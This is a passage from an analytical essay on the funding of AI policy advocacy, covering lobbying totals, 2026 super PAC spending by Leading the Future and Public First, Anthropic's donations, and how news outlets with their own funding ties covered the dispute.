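Readers should have known about the payment, because the network stood to gain from Anthropic's success far more directly than the Future of Life Institute gained from NBC's story. But nobody has produced evidence that the network influenced the article, which was about whether Anthropic could keep to its safety mission once it had shareholders. The network said its residents have full editorial independence. The Times had not responded by the time ZeroHedge published. Sun had also received Tarbell money, but Crosson replied that it paid for a different article, about data centres, which had disclosed the grant.

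The Omidyar Network is better known for supporting groups that campaign on AI's present harms, but it now also has tens of millions of dollars invested in a company whose leaders warn of catastrophe. Critics who treat the groups focused on present harms as having no stake in the industry will need to account for this investment.

OpenAI has alleged that Musk secretly backed its critics, the most serious claim of a hidden sponsor. Its website cites reports of a smear campaign led by Musk and his intermediaries. In April 2026 it asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The suspicion was not absurd, since Musk is an enemy of the company and once gave money to the Future of Life Institute. But Encode and the Midas Project both denied taking his money, and OpenAI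 has not shown that they did. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, called any suggestion that her group had another agenda "false and a distraction," according to The Decoder.

The two sides' methods are most alike in their use of paid video-makers. ControlAI, the campaign group described earlier, pays them to warn about AI, much as Build American AI pays influencers to support it. Such payments are ordinary advertising, but it matters whether each video disclosed them to viewers. A reporter could check this video by video for both campaigns.

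On the evidence so far, the hidden sponsors opposing stricter rules were sometimes the campaigners themselves, as with OpenAI's coalition. In the two clearest cases on the side of concern, a newsroom failed to pass on information that the funder had made public or did not hide. This difference would be more meaningful if people without a stake had searched both sides equally hard.

### Who pays the outlets that covered the dispute

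Most of the outlets that covered this dispute have ties to at least one side. The table lists the known ties of some of the outlets that matter most to the argument.

| Outlet | Known ties |
|---|---|
| Politico | Owner has a content deal with OpenAI |
| The Wall Street Journal | Owner has a content deal with OpenAI |
| Time | Benioff owns it; content deal with OpenAI; four Tarbell fellows |
| The New York Times | Is suing OpenAI |
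| Axios | Took OpenAI money for local newsrooms |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Fellowship money from OpenAI and Microsoft |
| NPR | $730,000 in Tarbell grants |
| Fortune | Tarbell partner newsroom |
| Bloomberg | Has hosted a Tarbell fellow |
| Semafor | Bankman-Fried once invested; hosted a Tarbell fellow briefly |
| Transformer | Tarbell publishes it; Coefficient Giving is the main funder |

Readers determined to find links between funding and coverage will find them. The Philadelphia Inquirer receives money from OpenAI and wrote about ControlAI's paid videos, coverage that OpenAI may have welcomed. A reader who applied the Examiner's method would call that suspicious, but the article was also a good local angle on a national story, and a newspaper with no AI money could have run it.

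Transformer is unusually open about its position. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* names its main funder and explains its belief that AI may soon transform society and could pose large-scale risks. Transformer promises to disclose the connection when it reports on a funder, bars staff from owning shares in companies they cover and accepts no advertising. These rules deal with hidden interests better than most newspapers' rules do. They don't remove the obvious conflict of interest, since a newsletter with different beliefs would probably not have got the grant. On 9 November 2026 its editor called for Jensen Huang to resign from Nvidia, which opposes limits on chip exports. Critics were able to notice the connection to Coefficient Giving because Transformer had published it.

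Less is public about the funding of the two writers who did most to trace the other side's money. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's published biography lists no funder for AI Panic, so subscribers or her own savings may pay for it. Model Republic's funding is also unclear, although Johnston's work at the Midas Project makes his sympathies plain. Both writers ask the people they cover to disclose their funding, and both would be more persuasive if they disclosed their own on a page like Transformer's.

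## How much money each side had and whether coverage followed it

People on each side say the other has more money, and both cite a total to support this. Critics of the companies cite $957 million in lobbying for 2023, while critics of the safety movement cite Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of the movement's donors, whose total reached $2.879 billion in October 2026. Neither figure measures what one side spent on AI policy in one year.

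### Lobbying and grants from 2023 to 2025

The $957 million figure comes from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. According to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, it is the amount that groups that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent on federal lobbying on all subjects that year. A bank that mentioned AI in a single filing would have added its whole federal lobbying budget to the total.

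Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate power, counted lobbyists instead of dollars. It found that 566 clients hired 3,410 lobbyists to work on AI in 2023, and that 85% of them represented companies or trade associations. This method counts a lobbyist once for each client, and the number of people was 2,136. Technology companies hired only a fifth of the 3,410. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most, 81, followed by the tax software company Intuit with 64. The count also includes lobbying on self-driving cars and facial recognition, so many of these lobbyists probably had nothing to do with rules against catastrophe. It is therefore a much better measure of how much of American business took an interest in AI than of how hard business fought the safety movement.

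OpenSecrets counted 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023 and 462 in 2024, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports that Public Citizen found 3,570 people lobbying on AI in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. That was an increase of about two-thirds from the comparable earlier figure of 2,136. The figure of 3,410 given for 2023 is not comparable because it is not a count of individual people.

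Lobbying on AI alone hit a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). That figure can only be an estimate, but it can be checked against Moore's total for 11 big technology companies, which together spent a little over $105 million on all their federal lobbying that year. Even if all of that went to AI, other clients must account for the rest of the $130 million.

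On the side of concern, the closest equivalent to lobbying is Open Philanthropy's funding for AI policy work, excluding its grants for technical research. Reporters traced two large grants in 2023, $5.5 million to RAND for work on AI risks and $11.8 million to the Horizon Institute, totaling $17.3 million. The real total was probably much higher, because the foundation also supported Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and other think tanks, though some of Horizon's money paid for fellows who worked on biosecurity.

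| Period | Side | Figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Industry | $957 million | All lobbying, on any subject, by groups that lobbied on AI |
| 2023 | Mostly industry | 2,136 people | Lobbyists on AI and related subjects, for any client |
| 2024 | Mostly industry | 462 organisations | Groups that lobbied on AI; no sum |
| 2025 | Mostly industry | $130 million | Estimated lobbying on AI |
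| 2023 | Concern | $17.3 million | Two policy grants only |
| Many years | Concern | $2.879 billion | Grants for policy and research, and money not yet given |
| 2026 elections | Industry | $27.9 million | Super PAC spending on federal candidates |
| 2026 elections | For stricter rules | $44.4 million | The same, including groups with other worries about AI |

### What the $2.879 billion includes

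In November 2025 Weiss-Blatt's total was more than $1 billion, which Fortune (2025) described as money for efforts to study or reduce existential risk. Her October 2026 total adds together past grants, transfers between organisations, grants a funder has recommended, and commitments she projects into the future, so the increase of nearly $1.9 billion in a year doesn't mean donors spent that much in that year.

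About 71% of the total, or $2.04 billion, comes from Coefficient Giving. Her main point, that one foundation dominates this field, is hard to dispute and would probably hold even if she counted only grants already paid.

The total is less useful as a measure of spending, because a map that includes transfers can count the same dollar twice. Horizon, for example, received $11.8 million and passed $390,000 to two other fellowship programmes. Adding up all the grants gives $12.19 million, although the donors gave $11.8 million. The overlap is small here, but it would be large if the map counted both a donation to a fund and everything the fund gave away. Projected commitments are a different problem, because they have had no chance to influence anything yet.

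Research spending is the biggest difficulty in comparing the two sides' money. A grant for a university to study why a model deceives its users may eventually help the case for regulation, and Weiss-Blatt can reasonably include it in a map of the movement. But that grant pays for students and computers, and no lobbying total includes the companies' spending on similar research.

### One set of budgets, five comparisons

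Suppose a foundation gives $100 million in a year for work on AI risk, $80 million of it for technical research and $20 million for policy. The companies spend $130 million on lobbying, which is Bloomberg Government's figure for 2025. They also spend $10 billion on AI research, including $200 million on making their models safe. All of these numbers except the $130 million are invented.

| Comparison | Foundation | Companies | Result |
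|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years of grants against one year of lobbying | $1 billion | $130 million | Foundation spends 7.7 times as much |
| All grants against lobbying | $100 million | $130 million | Companies spend 1.3 times as much |
| All grants against lobbying and safety research | $100 million | $330 million | Companies spend 3.3 times as much |
| Policy grants against lobbying | $20 million | $130 million | Companies spend 6.5 times as much |
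| All grants against lobbying and all research | $100 million | $10.13 billion | Companies spend 101 times as much |

People who quote Weiss-Blatt's total next to a year of lobbying spending are making the first comparison. Safety advocates who cite the size of the technology industry are often making the last one, which is just as misleading because most company research is meant to produce something to sell. The fourth comparison is the best for a dispute about laws, although lobbying totals omit what companies pay for advertising, conferences and friendly think tanks.

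### The super PACs of 2026

Election spending is easier to compare because both sides bought much the same thing and had to report their spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Leading the Future launched first, in August 2025, with $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that the group would support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding back the industry. The founders of a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife gave the group a combined $75 million.

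Accounts differ on whether OpenAI itself was involved. The company said Brockman gave in a personal capacity. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit arm, texted a reporter that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them." A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. Leamer may have said "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman, the company's president.

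The former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded the Public First network a few months later to oppose it. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, announced in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), though nobody outside the group can confirm that figure.

The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, published by the technology site The Next Web. Despite Public First's larger spending, Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on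 AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The industry's money may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner was no friendlier to the industry.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million more on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Gage found that it entered three competitive races and lost all three. The largest was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews defeated a senator she called "Data Center Darline." The Democrats Public First supported won, and most of the Republicans it supported lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so party probably affected the result more than either network's advertisements did.

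An early count by Transformer in April showed that committees against strict rules had spent $8.15 million and those in favour $3.56 million. By 6 November, the same tracker showed $27.9 million against and $44.4 million in favour. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the third quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected.

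Leading the Future's own publicity seems to have helped its opponents. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in effective altruism, told Curi (2026) that he began giving after he saw the group's early fundraising, because he didn't want a rich lobby to frighten politicians into silence. Curi's article, *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October. That figure includes gifts made directly to candidates, so it isn't comparable to a super PAC total.

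The lead of $16.5 million also depends on who counts as favouring AI safety. The tracker's $44.4 million includes money from groups Gage calls the AI Populists, which are funded by technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. They object mainly to who controls AI and don't necessarily fear a catastrophe. One of their committees, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending, and another, Guardrails Alliance, had raised $11.7 million together with its nonprofit arm. Subtracting both amounts leaves $28.7 million, almost level with the other side. That probably subtracts too much, since Guardrails is unlikely to have spent everything it raised on candidates.

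The tracker also covers only federal elections. Meta had set aside $65 million for its own super PACs, according to Moore, and created them mainly to influence state races. Industry may therefore have spent more than its opponents across all 2026 elections, even though it spent less on congressional races.

### What each network kept hidden

Both networks concealed something from voters. Public First Action had passed more than $11 million to its super PACs by the end of June, and the public could not see whose money it was. In Colorado it paid the Latino Victory Fund, which spent $1 million on advertisements for Manny Rutinel and another $1 million against his opponent. Neither organisation revealed the payment before Rutinel won his primary, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. The payment is a clearer case of hidden money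 on the side of AI risk concern than NBC's late disclosure about its Tarbell fellow.

Leading the Future named its donors, but it sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, so its reports don't show which consultants and advertising firms it used, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. The FEC had too few members to rule on the complaint.

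Public First's secrecy was worse because a donor's name is more useful to a voter than an advertising agency's. The newsletter Transformer, which shares Public First's views and has a funder in common with much of the safety movement, revealed the group's Colorado payment. In another article, *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, Transformer called Public First Action a "dark money" vehicle and noted the irony that the group wants AI companies to be more open.

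### Reconciling the election totals

Reporters published several totals for the same elections. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an investigation for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) counted $50.7 million in the primaries. The Intercept, a nonprofit news site, is suing OpenAI. Transformer's total was $72.3 million, and most of the gap comes from differences in what each outlet included.

| Spending | Amount |
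|---|---|
| Both networks in the primaries | $50.7 million |
| Leading the Future in the general election, to 26 October | $7.4 million |
| Public First in the general election, to 26 October | $1.1 million |
| The Intercept's figures added together | $59.2 million |
| Transformer's total on 6 November | $72.3 million |
| Difference | $13.1 million |

Sledge covered two networks and stopped a week before the vote. Leading the Future went on to spend about $2.6 million more, if the later estimate of $10 million for the general election is right. Together with Tomorrow Together's $4 million and the $1.2 million that Guardrails had spent by mid-October, that explains $7.8 million. The other $5.3 million could easily be late spending by Public First and money from smaller committees, such as one set up by AI company staff in New York.

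The Intercept's most quoted finding, that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to competitive general election races, also fits these numbers. About 31% of Leading the Future's $7.4 million, or $2.3 million, had gone to such races. They therefore received between 4% and 6% of the $59.2 million in direct spending, depending on how much of Public First's $1.1 million also went to them.

Some differences are harder to explain. The Intercept put spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million, about $2 million less than the sum of Stan's two figures. NPR (2026) had reported just over $15 million the day before the primary, probably before some of the last filings were in. Stan's total of $79 million for AI super PACs in all races came from a tracker run by the technology critic Molly White.

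In mid-October Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million. Three weeks later, after several more advertising purchases, the tracker run by their newsletter, Transformer, showed $27.9 million. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, a committee's corrected filings replace its earlier ones. That might explain the drop. The tracker may also have missed some purchases, since it recorded $3.2 million for the South Carolina race when news reports had $4.8 million. But even if all of the $6.7 million difference between White's total and Transformer's belonged to the industry side, that side would still have spent about $10 million less than its opponents.

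*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a much larger figure, $250 million, but about $170 million of that was cryptocurrency money. The remaining $80 million or so matches White's figure of $79 million for AI.

The amount a network said it had was a poor guide to what it spent. Leading the Future and its affiliates announced in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). They spent about $28 million on federal candidates and had a little over $20 million left. Some of the other $90 million or so may never have arrived, like Brockman's second gift. Some went to the network's nonprofit arm, whose advertising about AI in general doesn't count as spending on a candidate, and some went to staff and consultants. Even so, a politician who believes the $140 million figure may keep quiet about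 AI rules without anyone having to buy an advertisement.

### Anthropic's place in the totals

Any division of the money into two sides is unreliable because different totals count Anthropic on different sides. Public Citizen would class Anthropic's lobbyists as corporate. Bloomberg Government reported that Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than ever before. But totals of the money for AI safety include Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action.

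Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. If the group had raised $80 million by June, as it claims, Anthropic supplied about two-fifths of what it had raised by the end of July. But Anthropic (2026) said both gifts were only for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election. That seems to have surprised people, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that many had expected the first gift to pay for campaign advertisements.

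The restriction matters less than it appears to. If Public First Action would have spent $20 million on public education anyway, Anthropic's gift freed $20 million from other donors for elections. The gifts may also have raised the amount the group could legally spend on campaigns, because politics must not be its main purpose and a bigger education budget allows more political spending. Anthropic's gifts therefore probably led to more campaign advertisements, even though its dollars did not buy them directly.

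People at Anthropic also gave their own money. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's super PACs. Bores received $186,000 from the company's employees and Scott Wiener more than $110,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. OpenAI employees also supported candidates who favoured regulation, while their company's president funded the other network. The employees' gifts are hard to classify. They were personal choices and may reflect real fear, but many of the donors owned shares in the companies the rules would cover.

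By Yandle's test, Anthropic would gain from some of the rules it supports. A law requiring safety tests and published plans would cost it money, but would probably cost a less careful rival more, because Anthropic already does much of this work. Limits on selling chips to China would hold back Chinese competitors without restricting Anthropic's own products. These commercial advantages don't show that Anthropic's fears are insincere, since a company that believed in the danger would support the same rules.

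### Politico's funding stories in 2023 and 2024

In those two years Politico published at least eight features on who pays to influence AI policy.

| Date | Subject | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Rishi Sunak's advisers | Concern |
| October 2023 | Horizon fellows | Concern |
| November 2023 | Lobbyists' new AI business | Industry |
| December 2023 | Fellows paid partly by companies | Industry |
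| December 2023 | RAND and the Biden order | Concern |
| December 2023 | Effective altruists in Washington | Concern |
| March 2024 | The Future of Life Institute | Concern |
| May 2024 | The campaign led by IBM and Meta | Industry |

Five features were about the money behind concern and three were about industry money, but spending was not divided that way. Even if only 5% of the $957 million for 2023 concerned AI, that would be $48 million, nearly three times the policy grants that reporters had traced. The features therefore gave foundations more attention than their spending alone would justify. This supports the forum readers' complaint about Politico and goes against Weiss-Blatt's charge that the press went easy on the donors.

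Eight stories are too few to support a firm conclusion. The December 2023 feature on effective altruists was as much about the movement's culture as its money, and without it the count is four to three. A search of the whole archive might find more stories. The count covers only features, so it leaves out the many short items about companies in Politico's lobbying newsletter and can't test Weiss-Blatt's complaint about everyday news. A story can also deserve more attention than the amount of money involved would suggest, as the one on RAND did.

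The form of the coverage may have mattered more than the number of stories, because readers are more likely to remember a story about particular people than one about a trend. Reporters often covered company lobbying as a trend, using yearly counts from OpenSecrets and Public Citizen that included 2,136 unnamed people. They covered the foundations as a network of particular people who lived together, married each other and sat on each other's boards.

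The Associated Press report on AI lobbyists in 2024 shows how a trend story can blur the two sides. It quoted Varun Krovi as one of several technology lobbyists on the value of educating Congress. It named his employer, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, without explaining that the fund wanted stricter rules. It also quoted Max Tegmark on how hard it is for academics to match the industry's lobbying. It identified him as a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology but didn't mention the Future of Life Institute, which he leads and which also lobbies.

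### How reporters described the two networks

By 2026 most articles about AI money in elections mentioned both sides, as articles rarely had in 2023, but they didn't always describe the two sides in the same way. In April, Axios introduced Leading the Future as a group of executives and investors "pushing rapid AI development and lighter regulation." In June it introduced Public First Action as a nonprofit that "advocates for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight." Axios did report Anthropic's $20 million contribution to Public First Action, but it indicated that the funders had a business interest only in its description of Leading the Future.

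The contrast is sharper in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), which described Leading the Future as "billionaire-backed" and planning to "stack Congress" with allies, but said Anthropic's gift would help the company's fight for "responsible AI." The headline was wrong, since Anthropic had barred the money from going to candidates. In 2023 Politico had used "billionaire-backed" for Open Philanthropy's network. Anthropic's funding of a campaign to regulate its own industry was therefore described more kindly than Open Philanthropy's funding of congressional fellows had been.

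Other reporters were more even-handed. NPR attributed the spending for and against Bores to groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This treated the companies alike but made both links sound more direct than they were. Sledge described both networks as attempts by the AI industry to buy influence. Deborah Raji's camp would probably agree, but readers could easily miss that the networks were fighting each other over regulation. In October Curi named Coefficient Giving as a long-standing funder of safety groups and pointed out its ties to Anthropic's executives. She also printed a statement from Leading the Future and reported that some Democrats thought Guardrails might help elect Republicans less willing to regulate.

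Hashim and Irwin openly sympathised with the safety side. They wrote that Leading the Future was in "dire straits" and had hoped to buy policy with "obscene amounts of money," in a week when the safety committees were outspending it. They reported the safety committees' money mainly as good news, and Transformer didn't call those sums obscene. The newsletter was willing to criticise its allies, though, and had investigated Public First's secrecy earlier in the year.

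Reporters were slower to question the networks' claims of success. CNBC noted before the election that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries. White explains that such numbers mean little because a super PAC can give small sums to candidates who are certain to win and then take credit for all of them. She counted competitive races separately from safe ones and found that most of the crypto and AI money in the competitive races had backed losers.
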